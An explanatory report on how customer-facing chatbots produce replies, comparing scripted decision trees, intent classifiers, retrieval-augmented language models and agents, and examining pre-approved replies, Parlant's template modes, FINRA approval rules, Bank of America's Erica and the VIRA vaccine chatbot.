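# Customer-facing chatbots: pre-approved replies, open-ended replies and how their reliability is assured

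## How a customer-facing chatbot produces a reply and where a company can control it

A customer-facing chatbot is a computer program that answers an organisation's customers, in text or speech, in place of an employee or until one joins the conversation. Banks, airlines, shops and public offices use chatbots to answer questions about balances, deliveries, refunds and rules. Banks adopted chatbots early. Capital One launched one in 2017, and by 2022 over 98 million people in the US had used a bank's chatbot, according to the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023).

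Most of those early chatbots could send only messages that staff had written beforehand. Many newer ones compose each message with a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The Brazilian bank Itaú offers such a chatbot to about 300,000 customers and wants to extend it to all its customers by the end of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026). A wrong message can cost a customer money and bind or embarrass the company, so companies disagree about how much of the wording they should fix in advance.

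A hypothetical bank's chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month and sends four replies (single messages to the customer) in each, for a total of 400,000 replies. One customer writes, "You took $95 for my card's annual fee last week and I hardly use the thing. Can I get it back?" The bank's policy is to refund the annual fee to anyone who asks within 30 days of the charge and has held the card for at least two years. This customer has held it for three years, so the right answer is yes.

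### One question, three designs

In a scripted decision tree, the customer chooses from menus instead of asking a question in their own words. A bank customer might tap "cards", then "fees", then "annual fee", and see a message that somebody at the bank wrote months ago: "We refund the annual fee if you ask within 30 days of the charge and have held the card for at least two years." Some versions offer a text box and look for keywords, so that typing "fee" opens the fee menu. The same taps or keywords always produce the same message. The message is accurate, but the customer still has to work out whether they meet both conditions and where to send the request.

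Problems arise when the request isn't on the menu, or when the customer words it in a way nobody planned for. The CFPB collected complaints about "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps repeating the same unhelpful messages and offers no way to reach a person. One customer with a card payment due that day got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee as a result.

An intent classifier lets customers use their own words. An intent is a category of request, such as "refund annual fee" or "replace a lost card", to which the bank attaches a reply or an action. According to *Intents*, part of Google Cloud's documentation for its chatbot-building product Dialogflow, staff give each intent some example phrases, and software trained on those examples matches each new message to the closest intent. The software also extracts details such as a date or a place. The chatbot then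 sends the response staff wrote for that intent. This is often a template, an approved reply with blanks that the bank's systems fill in, such as "We charged your annual fee of [amount] on [date]. You can ask for a refund until [date]."

The customer gets the right reply only if the classifier matches the message to the right intent. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) presents 13,083 banking queries sorted into 77 intents, some of them very similar. For example, asking for help finding a lost card is one intent and asking whether a card still works after being found is another, though the two messages share most of their important words. The fee question could also be misclassified, since "I hardly use the thing" sounds a lot like the start of a request to close the card. If the classifier picks "close card", the customer gets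 a reply that staff approved word for word but that answers the wrong question. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (Bolshinsky, Kupiec and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the known weakness of the older pipeline, because no later step corrects an early mistake.

The best classifier that Casanueva and colleagues tested in 2020 assigned about 94% of test queries to the right intent when trained on all the training data, and about 85% when trained on ten examples per intent. Those figures are old, and Bolshinsky and colleagues note that large language models often beat the smaller classifiers of that period at the same task.

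But better sorting doesn't help when the right category is missing. *REIC* (2025), a paper on classifying requests in large customer service operations, reports that the number of request categories, or intents, keeps growing as companies add products, and that the categories differ between product lines. Bank of America's assistant Erica, for instance, works from more than 700 intents, according to American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*. A chatbot's coverage is the share of customer questions for which the approved replies contain a correct answer.

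The last design, retrieval-augmented generation, has no list of replies. Software finds relevant documents, and a language model answers from them. The bank cuts its policies, price lists and help pages into passages and indexes them. When a message comes in, the software looks for the passages closest to it, either by shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. It pastes the best few into the model's input, along with the conversation so far and the bank's standing instructions. The model then writes the reply one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing at each step among several likely continuations. This is open-ended generation, in which each reply is newly worded. The customer might read, "Probably, yes. The fee went out last week, so you're well inside the 30 days, and you qualify if you've had the card for two years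 or more."

That answer is more useful than the decision tree's because it addresses what the customer said about last week, but nobody at the bank has read it. It can go wrong in two places. The search may retrieve the wrong passage, such as last year's fee policy or the policy for a different card, or the model may garble the right one, for example by dropping the two-year condition. A fluent statement that is false or that the sources don't support is called a hallucination.

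A bank's documents can be hard to search because some are out of date. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in a simulated bank with 698 documents. One task includes both expired and current promotion notices, so the chatbot has to work out today's date before it can recommend an account.

### What changes when the chatbot can act

The retrieval chatbot could only give a conditional answer, "you qualify if", because the bank's documents contain the policy but not the customer's history. An agent is a language model that can also use the bank's other software to look up and change accounts. To do this, the model writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as "get card account" and a customer number. The bank's system runs the function and returns the result. The model then makes another request or writes its reply. Bolshinsky and colleagues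 point out that this resembles the older pipeline, because choosing a function is much like choosing an intent, and filling in its inputs is much like extracting a date or an amount.

Companies can use an agent only for requests that need one. *Compliance Brain Assistant* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for Meta's compliance staff in which a small model first sorts each question. General questions get one round of retrieval and a written answer. Questions about a particular internal record go to an agent, which calls one tool after another until it has enough information to answer. The small model sorted 13 of 15 test questions correctly. Fifteen questions are too few to say much about the error rate, but the two errors show that the sorting step can introduce mistakes.

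One of the test tasks that Shi and colleagues wrote is close to the fee question. A customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, then check for open disputes, replacement cards on order, the age of the account and any unpaid balance. It finds $75 owing, which the customer agrees to pay. It must then check whether the bank has tried within the past year to talk this customer out of closing the card, ask for the reason and log it. After these steps, the policy is to offer a one-year fee waiver to any customer of two years or more who complains about the fee. This customer has held the card for three years but doesn't know about the waiver, so it will come up only if the agent mentions it. The CFPB had worried that automated systems may be less likely to waive fees.

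Shi and colleagues score the agent on the state of the bank's records at the end of the conversation, so a courteous exchange that leaves a wrong entry counts as a failure. A bank should judge its chatbot the same way, because it can correct a wrong sentence in the next message, but a card closed by mistake is harder to undo. Approving the wording of replies does not prevent wrong actions. The bank has to decide separately which functions the chatbot may call, up to what amount, and whether the customer must confirm first.

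A chatbot's freedom to word its replies is separate from its freedom to take actions. A chatbot that sends only fixed replies can still move money, because an intent can trigger an action as well as a message, and one that words its replies freely may have no access to accounts. Some banks now allow both free wording and actions. The newsletter Business Conversations reported in August 2026 that Commerzbank's assistant Ava converses in natural language and can order or block a card during the conversation.

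### Where the company can step in

A company can first control a chatbot's replies before launch, through pre-approval, a rule that authorised staff must accept the wording of a reply before any customer can receive it. The resulting fixed list of replies and templates is called the approved reply set. Pre-approval suits decision trees and intent classifiers because people have to write their replies anyway.

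A company can also use a language model and still restrict what customers see. In the strictest setting of Parlant, a toolkit for building chatbots, the model drafts a message that the customer never sees. The system uses the draft to pick the best-fitting approved template, or sends a stock "no match" message if nothing fits, as Parlant's *Canned Responses* explains. *Mitigating AI Risks for Customer Service Chatbots* (2024), by Gesser, Pastore and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, suggests a looser variant for high-stakes questions, in which the chatbot works as a search engine that points customers to excerpts from pre-approved documents and writes no answer of its own.

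If the model does write the answer, the company can check the draft before it goes out. Under live human approval, an employee accepts, edits or rejects each draft. At the example bank that means 400,000 drafts a month, or about nine a minute, day and night. A guardrail checks automatically, and can block or change both the chatbot's replies and the customer's incoming messages. IBM's *Customize message flow*, the documentation for one of its chat products, describes hooks for software at both points. For the fee question, a guardrail might hold back any reply that promises a refund unless the account lookup has confirmed that the customer qualifies. The company then needs a way to continue the blocked conversation, usually a handoff, in which the chatbot passes it to a human employee. Gesser and colleagues suggest automatic handoffs for high-impact requests.

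The remaining control is review after the chatbot has replied. In monitored deployment, the chatbot replies freely within limits while the company logs its conversations, reads a sample and corrects the errors it finds. If the example bank reads one conversation in a hundred, its staff see 1,000 conversations and 4,000 replies a month. Review comes too late for a customer who has already read a wrong answer, but it can prevent later customers from getting the same one.

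Reviewers need to be careful with the containment rate, a popular measure of the share of enquiries that end without involving a human employee. American Banker gives about 43% for Bank of America's chatbot for corporate clients. But the rate also includes customers who close the window because the chatbot keeps repeating unhelpful replies, so a high rate can mean that the answers are good or that the company's phone number is hard to find.

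Companies can vary these controls by topic. For example, Parlant lets a developer allow free wording in general but switch to approved templates when the conversation turns to, say, payments.

### Approving a text and approving a system that writes texts

It may seem that a bank could have it both ways, by collecting everything the language model might say and approving all of it. The numbers rule this out. Take a reply of 50 words and suppose that only two words would be acceptable at each position. The number of possible replies is 2 multiplied by itself 50 times:

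2^50 ≈ 1.13 × 10^15

If each of the 50 word positions in a reply left a choice of two words, the bank would need about 235 million years to send every version once at 400,000 replies a month. In real sentences, words depend on their neighbours, and at many positions only one will fit. But if just 20 of the 50 positions leave a choice of two, there are still 2^20 versions, a little over a million, of one answer to one question.

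Most of those versions mean the same thing. A consultant told American Banker that a language model asked the same question five times gives five different answers, and all five might be fine. But approving the meaning isn't enough, because a wrong version can differ from a correct one by a single word, as with "you can ask within 30 days" and "you can ask after 30 days." A reviewer who has read a thousand correct versions has no guarantee that the next one will be correct. Even if the model is set to take its likeliest word every time, the bank can't list every reply in advance, since each customer phrases the question differently and has had a different conversation up to that point.

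A compliance team can read every reply in an approved set, since 700 replies of 50 words each come to 35,000 words. When the team approves a reply, it knows exactly what customers will see, but not whether the chatbot will send that reply to the right customer. With templates, the team also has to trust the data that fills the blanks.

Approving a system that writes text means approving a combination of model, instructions, documents, functions and guardrails. No one can inspect all of its output, so the approver has to rely on assurance, which is evidence from test conversations before launch and samples of real ones afterwards that the system is reliable enough for its purpose. This evidence can be used to estimate how often replies go wrong, but it can't certify the particular reply that the customer asking about a fee is about to read. An approved sentence stays the same until somebody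 edits it, though a change of policy can make it false, whereas a new model version, a reworded instruction or new documents can change what the system writes about fees even if no one has edited any text on the subject. The bank then has to test again.

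## The case for approving every reply in advance

Companies that approve every reply in advance treat a chatbot's message as a statement by the company. A bank customer who reads that the annual fee is refundable for 30 days may wait until day 29 to ask for a refund. Someone in the bank's legal or product team would read that sentence before it went out in a letter, and supporters of pre-approval see no reason to treat a chat window differently. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, agrees that the company is responsible for the message. It tells firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them.

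A language model may write an equally confident sentence whether or not it has found the right policy. Banks let thousands of call-centre employees talk to customers without reading every sentence from a script, but an employee who isn't sure about the refund deadline can put the caller on hold and ask a colleague. The customer also keeps a written copy of a chatbot's mistake.

Supporters add that no error rate is acceptable for some statements, such as when a bank tells customers their balance or the deadline for disputing a charge. A shop, by contrast, can tolerate a chatbot that sometimes recommends the wrong size of jumper.

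Fixed text is also easy to check and correct. Suppose the example bank discovers that its approved refund reply gives the wrong deadline. Everyone who asked received the same mistake, which is a drawback of fixed replies. But the bank can fix the reply with one edit, search its logs for the old wording and write to every customer who received it. If a language model had worded each answer afresh, the bank would first have to work out which of several thousand answers gave the wrong deadline.

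### How Erica answers a question

Bank of America has run a chatbot of this kind, called Erica, since 2018. Its developers wanted to reduce phone calls from customers who couldn't find the right screen in the mobile app to order a chequebook or look up a transaction. With Erica, customers can ask in plain English. By August 2025 it had served nearly 50 million users and was averaging more than 58 million interactions a month, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025).

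Erica sorts requests by intent, and each intent leads to either a curated answer or a rule-based workflow. American Banker gives the example of a customer who wants to send Jorge $20 from a checking account for last week's lunch. Erica classifies this as a probable payment through Zelle, a US money transfer service. It finds Jorge in the customer's contacts, fills in the amount, puts the lunch in the memo field and shows the customer the result to confirm.

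When a customer asks a question, Erica often shows a list of common questions and has the customer pick the closest one. If none fits, it suggests related topics or offers a live chat, a phone call or an appointment with an employee. This partly solves the misclassification problem, because a customer who wants a refund and sees only questions about closing a card can tell that Erica has misclassified the request before reading any answer.

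The bank built most of this itself. A bank executive told Tearsheet, a financial technology publication, that no vendor could supply what the bank wanted ten years ago, and that the products that could parse ordinary language couldn't handle financial terms. So the bank started from open-source language software and hired linguistics PhDs to work with its developers and designers. It also put legal, risk and compliance staff on the team.

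Erica's 700 or so intents cover nearly everything customers ask about consumer banking, according to Jorge Camargo, Bank of America's head of digital platforms. In *What 3.2 Billion AI Conversations Taught Bank of America*, a spring 2026 interview on the podcast Banking Transformed, he says the bank had expected customers' questions to be complicated. Once it had identified the topics, the bank could find the right expert for each and improve the answers one by one.

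If Camargo is right, customers word the same few hundred questions in millions of ways, so pre-approval is much more practical in consumer banking than the variety of human language would suggest. But the list took years to build. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told Fortune (2025) that Erica could once answer only 200 questions. Even 700 topics that cover what most customers ask may miss the detail that matters to one of them. For example, a correct reply about annual fees can leave out what happens if the customer switched cards halfway through the year.

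### Why the bank won't accept being wrong 2% of the time

American Banker's interviews with seven of the bank's executives, published around January 2026, contain the clearest defence of Erica's design. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the chief technology and information officer, said that about 98% of popular language models' answers were now free of hallucinations. "Can I be wrong 2% in telling a customer something?" he asked, and answered no. Nikki Katz, the bank's head of digital, made the same point by comparing banking with a search for local children's football programmes, where a few mistakes matter much less.

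A rough calculation shows why 2% worries a bank this large. About 40% of the time, customers come to Erica with a question. The rest of the time they are mostly looking at notifications, such as a warning that a subscription has gone up. If 40% of the 58 million monthly interactions are questions and 2% of the answers are wrong, then

58 million × 0.40 × 0.02 ≈ 464,000

customers a month would get a wrong answer. The real number could be quite different, since one customer may account for several interactions and many hallucinations are harmless. Newer models may also do better than 98%. But even an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 23,000 wrong answers a month.

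Still, Gopalkrishnan's argument is weaker than it seems, because a rule that a bank can never be wrong would rule out Erica. Erica can pick the wrong intent, and the executives gave American Banker no figure for how often it does.

A better version of the argument is that customers are more likely to notice the mistakes a pre-approved system makes. When Erica picks the wrong intent, the customer gets a true statement about something else, and will often notice and try again. When a language model drops the two-year condition from the refund policy, its reply is on topic but false, and the customer has no way to notice. Customers may still miss a mismatched pre-approved reply. For example, two cards may have different refund deadlines, and a customer could easily miss that the reply is about the wrong card, which is a reason to name the card in the reply.

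Supporters also argue that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a customer who gets no answer can phone the bank, while one who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to. The bank reports that more than 98% of Erica's users find the information they need, and it seems comfortable with the less than 2% who don't.

Gopalkrishnan's second reason was cost rather than accuracy. Customers type short requests, and he thought using a large language model to sort them would be expensive overkill.

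### Testing fixed replies and keeping records of them

Steven Ramirez, who runs the consultancy Beyond the Arc, told American Banker that a bank can validate the kind of model behind Erica, track how its performance drifts over time and count on it to behave almost identically each time. Fixed replies make such tests simple. The bank can keep a file of, say, 5,000 real questions, each labelled with the correct reply. After every change to the chatbot, it runs the questions again and lists any that now get a different reply. A computer can do the comparison by checking whether the text is identical. If the chatbot writes new replies each time, a person or another program has to judge whether two different paragraphs mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong.

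Ramirez also acknowledged that a more rigid system, unlike a language model, can't make inferences about new situations. A test file has the same weakness, since it contains only the questions somebody thought to include.

Fixed wording also guarantees that a required sentence appears. The version of Erica for corporate clients begins by telling them that it isn't a live person, because the bank's lawyers asked for this disclosure. A company can instruct a language model to say the same thing at the start of every conversation, but the company would then have to check that the model does so. It is simpler to insert the sentence automatically, which a company can do without fixing the wording of any other reply.

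Approving replies in advance can help a company respond quickly in an emergency, because the slow work of review is already done. When wildfires hit Los Angeles, the bank had long since reviewed Erica's replies about its help for customers after disasters. Camargo says the team only had to connect them to mentions of Los Angeles or wildfires and send them to customers in the affected postcodes.

The review Camargo describes is looser than one might expect. He says legal, risk and compliance staff worked with the designers from the first day. Together they built a process that lets the team adjust the system and add answers every week or so, because separate paperwork for each change would have been impossible. Camargo calls the bank "a battleship, not a speedboat", but he doesn't describe anyone signing off each reply. Erica shows that a bank can serve tens of millions of people with curated,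 reviewed text, but it is weaker evidence for a strict rule that a named person must approve every change of wording.

The bank's wealth managers use a much bigger library, Ask Merrill, a sister product of Erica. It holds about 10,000 answers drawn from the bank's policies and from staff writers, and about 23,000 employees use it each month. The bank updates the answers every year, and some of them more often. At 50 words each, 10,000 answers would come to half a million words that the bank has to keep accurate.

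### Has Erica become generative since?

Bank of America apparently did not let a language model write Erica's replies to customers, at least up to the summer of 2026. Lazzaro (2026) reported in *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* that the bank rebuilt Erica's platform in 2025 to work with newer models, but a platform that can run a language model doesn't have to let it write to customers. Speaking a few months later, Camargo said that the first Erica matched each question to the best available answer, and that language models would make much richer conversations possible.

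In June 2026 Moynihan said the bank keeps Erica constrained enough to give the right answers (Crosman, 2026, *'The data has to be perfect'*). He expected a more free-form system to replace it someday, but was in no hurry while the current one worked. The following month Bank of America (2026) announced that it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 employees use when they help customers. So the bank will let a language model write for employees, who can catch mistakes, before it lets one write for customers.

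The bank's doubts are therefore about particular uses of language models. Where it does use them, it samples their output for human review, has one model judge another's answers and restricts the data they can reach, according to *Bank of America's Hari Gopalkrishnan on AI, Innovation, and the Customer Experience*, published by the securities industry trade association SIFMA. Moynihan's "someday" also suggests that the bank considers curated answers the best choice for now, a weaker position than saying a bank should never let a model write to customers.

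### When US brokers must approve a message first

The executives who spoke to American Banker about Erica's design talked about accuracy and cost, and none said the law required it. US brokerage firms, however, are sometimes legally required to approve messages before using them. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210), this duty depends first on who receives a written message. A retail investor is anyone who doesn't count as an institution, and a registered principal is a supervisor at the firm with the right qualification.

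| Category | Recipients | Must a principal approve it before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | No, but the firm must have procedures for supervising and reviewing it |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Yes, with exceptions |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Not necessarily; the firm sets its own review procedures |

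The exceptions are broad. A principal doesn't have to approve a retail communication in advance if it contains no investment recommendation and doesn't otherwise promote the firm's products or services. Posts on an interactive online forum, which in practice mostly means social media, don't need advance approval either. The firm must still supervise both kinds of message as it would correspondence. Some research material is also exempt, as is text that another firm has already filed with FINRA and had cleared.

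In May 2024 FINRA said that a chatbot's messages may fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them, and that the firm must supervise them accordingly. This doesn't ban open-ended replies or require a principal to approve everything a chatbot sends.

Suppose the example bank has a brokerage arm with its own chatbot. One template reads, "Our cash account now pays [rate]. You can open one in the app." It promotes a product and 3,000 customers see it in a month, so a principal must approve it before any customer sees it. Another template reads, "Your trade settled on [date]." It reaches just as many people but doesn't promote anything, so it needs no prior approval.

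Now suppose the chatbot uses a language model, which writes to one customer, "With your savings, you'd be better off in our index fund." This is the riskiest of the three messages because it recommends an investment to a particular person. But only one person has received that wording. If the firm counts each message separately, this one is correspondence, and no principal has to see it first. Other rules still apply, including Regulation Best Interest, a federal standard for recommendations to retail customers.

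Counting recipients literally could require approval for a standard advert but not for personal investment advice. FINRA's answer on chatbots leaves open whether thirty differently worded versions of the same recommendation are thirty pieces of correspondence or one retail communication. Its guidance on seminars treats a sales script as a retail communication if a firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors in 30 days. An approved chatbot reply is much like a script, so it may be treated the same way, and a popular reply will pass 25 readers within minutes.

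The rule's record-keeping requirements suit fixed replies well. For each retail communication, the firm must keep a copy, the dates of first and last use, the name of any principal who approved it and the date of approval. A library of 700 replies needs 700 entries, plus a new one for each revision. Firms that use generative AI to write chatbot messages have much more to store. *Communications with the Public*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists supervising and keeping both the messages and the chat sessions among effective practices.

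FINRA also reviews text that qualified people have already approved. Firms must file certain retail communications with the regulator, and a principal must approve each one before filing. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Of 4,501 filed before first use, 24% were noncompliant. These figures come from FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), which proposes to let firms decide which retail communications need approval in advance.

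Some of these were technical violations, and adverts for funds are harder to get right than a message about a lost card. The figures also don't include the bad drafts that the principals stopped. But they do show that approval doesn't guarantee a message is correct. If one in ten of a chatbot's approved investment replies broke the rules, each of those replies would break them in the same way for every customer who received it.

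### Drug companies, a talking doll and a therapy chatbot

Drug companies pre-approve answers through a process called medical, legal and regulatory review. If the company is preparing an answer for doctors about prescribing a drug to patients with kidney disease, a medical reviewer compares the draft with the trial evidence, and a lawyer looks for claims that could get the company sued. A regulatory specialist checks it against the drug's label, the prescribing information approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The company then stores the approved answer with its references. A chatbot restricted to that library can give a doctor the kidney answer at any hour. If the doctor asks about liver disease and nobody has approved an answer, the chatbot has to pass the question to a person.

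US law mostly doesn't require this procedure. It forbids false or misleading drug promotion, but companies generally send promotional material to the FDA when they first use it and don't have to wait for permission. The rules are stricter for some products, such as drugs that reached the market through accelerated approval. Companies use the internal committee to make sure they can defend every sentence later.

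Drug promotion also shows why reviewers need to see a whole reply. One approved sentence may describe a drug's benefit and another its main risk. If the chatbot sends only the first, the reply is misleading even though reviewers approved every word. Rule 2210 similarly forbids brokers to leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead.

Other companies have chosen scripts even though no regulator required each line to be approved. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll that went on sale in 2015, sent a child's speech over the internet to software that picked a response from about 8,000 recorded lines. Writers had composed all of them, so Mattel could know in advance everything the doll might say about subjects such as a dead pet or a child's weight. It could not predict what children would say, however, so a line that was harmless in itself could still be a terrible reply. Dull replies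 were safer than shocking ones for both the children and Mattel's brand.

Woebot, a chatbot that the psychologist Alison Darcy launched in 2017, offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people question unhelpful thoughts. Software interpreted users' messages, but people wrote Woebot's replies, with advice from clinicians. The reason for caution was that someone who writes to a therapy chatbot late at night may be in no condition to spot a bad answer, and there may be nobody else around to correct it.

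## The case for letting a language model choose among approved replies

A chatbot with 700 carefully reviewed replies still has to work out which one a customer needs. "They took it twice and the woman on the phone said she'd sort it, has she?" is a question about a refund that never uses the word. Software that looks for keywords would miss it, but a language model would probably recognise it, and could also use the rest of the conversation, such as an earlier mention of the annual fee. Some companies therefore use a language model to interpret the question but let it reply only in wording that staff have approved.

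When a chatbot misunderstands a question, even sound advice can be absurd. In October 2021, a user told Ask Jamie, the chatbot on the website of Singapore's Ministry of Health, that their daughter had tested positive for Covid, and asked what to do. It recommended condoms or abstinence, which was presumably correct advice for some other infection. The ministry switched the chatbot off after screenshots spread online, Malay Mail (2021) reported. GovTech (2019), the Singapore government's technology agency, had explained that Ask Jamie looks for keywords, and had asked citizens not to confuse it with background information. A language model choosing from the same replies would be very unlikely to make this mistake, and people could give as much background as they liked.

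Approved wording also limits the damage when somebody tries to make a chatbot misbehave. Johns Hopkins University and IBM launched VIRA, a chatbot that answers questions about Covid vaccines, in July 2021. *Benchmark Data and Evaluation Framework for Intent Discovery Around COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (Gretz, Toledo and colleagues, 2022) reports that VIRA received two days of toxic messages at the end of that month, apparently from people trying to break it. But VIRA can only send messages that vaccine scientists have approved, as Johns Hopkins tells its users, so the worst an attacker could get was an approved reply that didn't fit the conversation.

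### Four steps from a question to a reply

Parlant, the chatbot toolkit whose strict mode hides the model's draft from customers, answers a question in four steps. Suppose the example bank paid $95 into a customer's account on 3 December, and the customer asks, "Has my refund gone through?"

1. The model drafts a reply in its own words. It works from the conversation, the results of any lookups and the bank's rules, which take the form "When X, then Y", as *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (2025), a paper on Parlant's engine, explains. The draft might read, "Good news! Your $95 came through on 3 December."
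2. The software searches the approved set for templates that resemble the draft. It might find "We paid your refund of [amount] on [date]", "We haven't paid this refund yet" and a few others about refunds.
3. The software fills in the blanks with data from the lookup.
4. The model compares these candidates with its draft and picks the one that fits best. The customer reads, "We paid your refund of $95 on 3 December."

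Drafting first lets the search compare a reply with other replies, which helps because a question often shares few words with its answer. The search can still miss the right template, and then the model can't choose it. Templates with blanks are especially hard to match, so Parlant lets developers attach sample drafts to each one. Developers can also restrict a template to one stage of a conversation, such as confirming an order, so that the model has fewer candidates to mix up.

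A bank can use the model's draft to choose an approved reply instead of sending the draft itself. One advantage is that the approved wording corrects small errors, since the draft only has to be good enough to find the right template. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to request a fee refund, and the model's draft says 60 days and omits the two-year condition. The closest template is probably still the one about fee refunds, which gives the correct 30 days and states the condition.

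### If the bank hasn't paid the refund

Suppose the bank hasn't paid the refund. The lookup finds no completed payment, so it supplies no amount or date. Parlant never selects a template whose data are missing, however closely the template matches the draft. In an example from its documentation, a template that quotes the ID of a successful transaction can't reach a customer unless a lookup has run successfully and supplied the ID. So even if the model hallucinates a payment and drafts "Good news! Your $95 came through," it can't send the template about paid refunds.

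The model then has to choose from the remaining replies. The right one is "We haven't paid this refund yet", which it can choose only if the search found it. If none of the replies fits, strict mode sends the no-match message, which the bank can word itself, for example "I can't answer that here. Shall I pass you to a colleague?"

This rule is the best argument for the method, because it makes a statement about a customer's money depend on the bank's records. But the bank benefits only if it designs its templates with the rule in mind. "Yes, your refund has gone through!" has no blanks, so the model could send it whether or not the bank had paid anything. The model might also send "We haven't paid this refund yet" after the refund has arrived, if the lookup crashes or checks the customer's other card. A careful bank would make that template depend on data too: "As of [time], we haven't paid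 a refund to your card ending [digits]."

### Looser modes

Parlant recommends strict mode to companies that are nervous about language models, and suggests they can loosen it later. In fluid mode, the model uses an approved reply if one fits well and otherwise writes its own. The customer asking about a refund would probably still get the template, but one who asks whether a refund affects their loyalty points might get a newly written answer. Developers can also use fluid mode while building a chatbot to find gaps in the approved set, since each new answer is a candidate for a template.

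Composited mode, which sits between the two, sends the model's own draft after the model has edited it to imitate the style of the approved replies. The documentation doesn't describe anything that holds the draft to their content. *Utterance Templates*, an earlier version of Parlant's documentation, instead describes a model rewording the templates to suit the conversation. The mode can help a company keep a consistent tone of voice, but it isn't a form of pre-approval, because in both versions customers read sentences that nobody has approved.

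When a conversation touches on two topics with different modes, Parlant applies the stricter one. A chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India also treats high-risk questions more strictly, answering them with templates written by experts, while a language model answers the others from curated medical guidelines (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*). The hard part is deciding which questions are high-risk, because users' messages are short, often mix languages and may leave out symptoms. A woman with a dangerous complication could easily seem to be asking a routine question.

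### How an approved reply can still be false

Choosing the template closest to the draft doesn't check the draft against the bank's policy. Suppose the bank sells travel insurance that covers stolen luggage but not lost phones. A customer asks about a lost phone, and the model wrongly drafts, "Yes, you're covered for that." The search then finds the approved reply "Yes, that is covered," which staff approved for questions about luggage. The reply is false for a lost phone, and the customer has no way to tell. The four steps can correct a wrong number in a draft, but they will usually leave a wrong yes or no unchanged.

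Parlant's introductory example has this weakness. A customer asks whether an item is in stock, and the chatbot picks the template "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?" The template has no blanks, so the missing-data rule can't block it if the item has sold out. The shop could add a blank for the number of items left. The bank could replace "Yes, that is covered" with "Yes, your policy covers [item] up to [amount]", and fill both blanks from the policy records. A customer who asked about a phone would then at least notice if the reply was about luggage. But replies that repeat the whole question sound stiff, and the bank needs more of them.

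Unapproved wording can also get into a strict chatbot through features that developers add for convenience. Parlant lets the model fill some blanks. This is fairly harmless in "Can I ask why you'd like to return [item]?", since the customer has just named the item. But in "We can't refund this because [reason]", the model would be writing the part of the sentence most likely to start a dispute. A developer can also have software write a new no-match message each time, or let a lookup tool return a complete answer that becomes a candidate reply. The model also normally writes its own short acknowledgements, such as "Got it," while the customer waits, and one like "Sure, I'll sort that out" would be awkward just before a refusal. A company that wants approved wording only has to supply its own acknowledgements and avoid the other features.

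Even if staff have approved every word, they haven't approved the conversations. With 700 replies, the number of possible sequences of three is

700 × 700 × 700 = 343,000,000

One person reading every sequence at ten seconds each would need about 109 years without a break. Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense that no conversation would produce, so the number overstates the problem. But some plausible sequences mislead even though each reply is fine by itself. Suppose a customer asks about the annual fee and is told, "We refund the fee if you ask within 30 days and have held the card for at least two years." They write, "I've only had mine since March." If the chatbot answers, "No problem! You can request it in the app," the customer will reasonably conclude that the bank has waived the condition. Staff may have approved the second reply for people who asked where to find the form.

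Short, friendly replies cause most of this trouble because their meaning depends on what came before. A bank can write replies that make sense on their own. It can also use its logs to find and review the sequences that customers see most often, though this leaves rare sequences unreviewed.

### How often chatbots pick the right reply

Parlant's documentation is good evidence of how the software works. It claims that a pre-approved set of replies completely eliminates the risk of hallucinated output, but it includes no test results, so it is poor evidence of how well the software performs. Tests of other chatbots and models that choose from fixed lists suggest that wrong choices are common.

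VIRA is one of the best-documented chatbots of this kind. Experts wrote several short answers for each of 181 vaccine concerns, and a classifier matched each message to one concern or to none. Gretz and colleagues, who include VIRA's developers, tested the classifier on 2,139 phrasings, mostly written by paid volunteers. When it picked a concern, it was right 88% of the time (precision), and it found the right concern for 77% of all the phrasings (recall). At these rates, out of 100 questions VIRA would answer about 77 correctly and 10 or 11 wrongly, and find no match for the other 12 or 13. When it finds no match, it offers a menu of its three best guesses, much as Erica does.

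Real users were probably harder to understand. Gretz and colleagues took 200 real messages, paired half with the concern VIRA had chosen and half with a different, random concern, and asked people whether each pair had the same meaning. VIRA's results matched their judgements on 85% of the pairs. This figure overstates VIRA's accuracy in choosing concerns, because a random concern hardly ever matches and most of those pairs were easy to get right. If nearly all of the 30 errors were among the 100 pairs that used VIRA's choice, VIRA chose wrongly for real users almost 30% of the time. Some of those users may still have found the answer useful, since a reply about a related concern can contain what they wanted.

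Users' opinions were similarly mixed. Weeks, Sangha and colleagues (2023) surveyed 58 people for *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*. Of these, 78% disagreed that VIRA's responses were irrelevant, but only half agreed that it "understood me well". Some of the health workers they interviewed wanted more detailed replies, or replies that reflected how much the user already knew.

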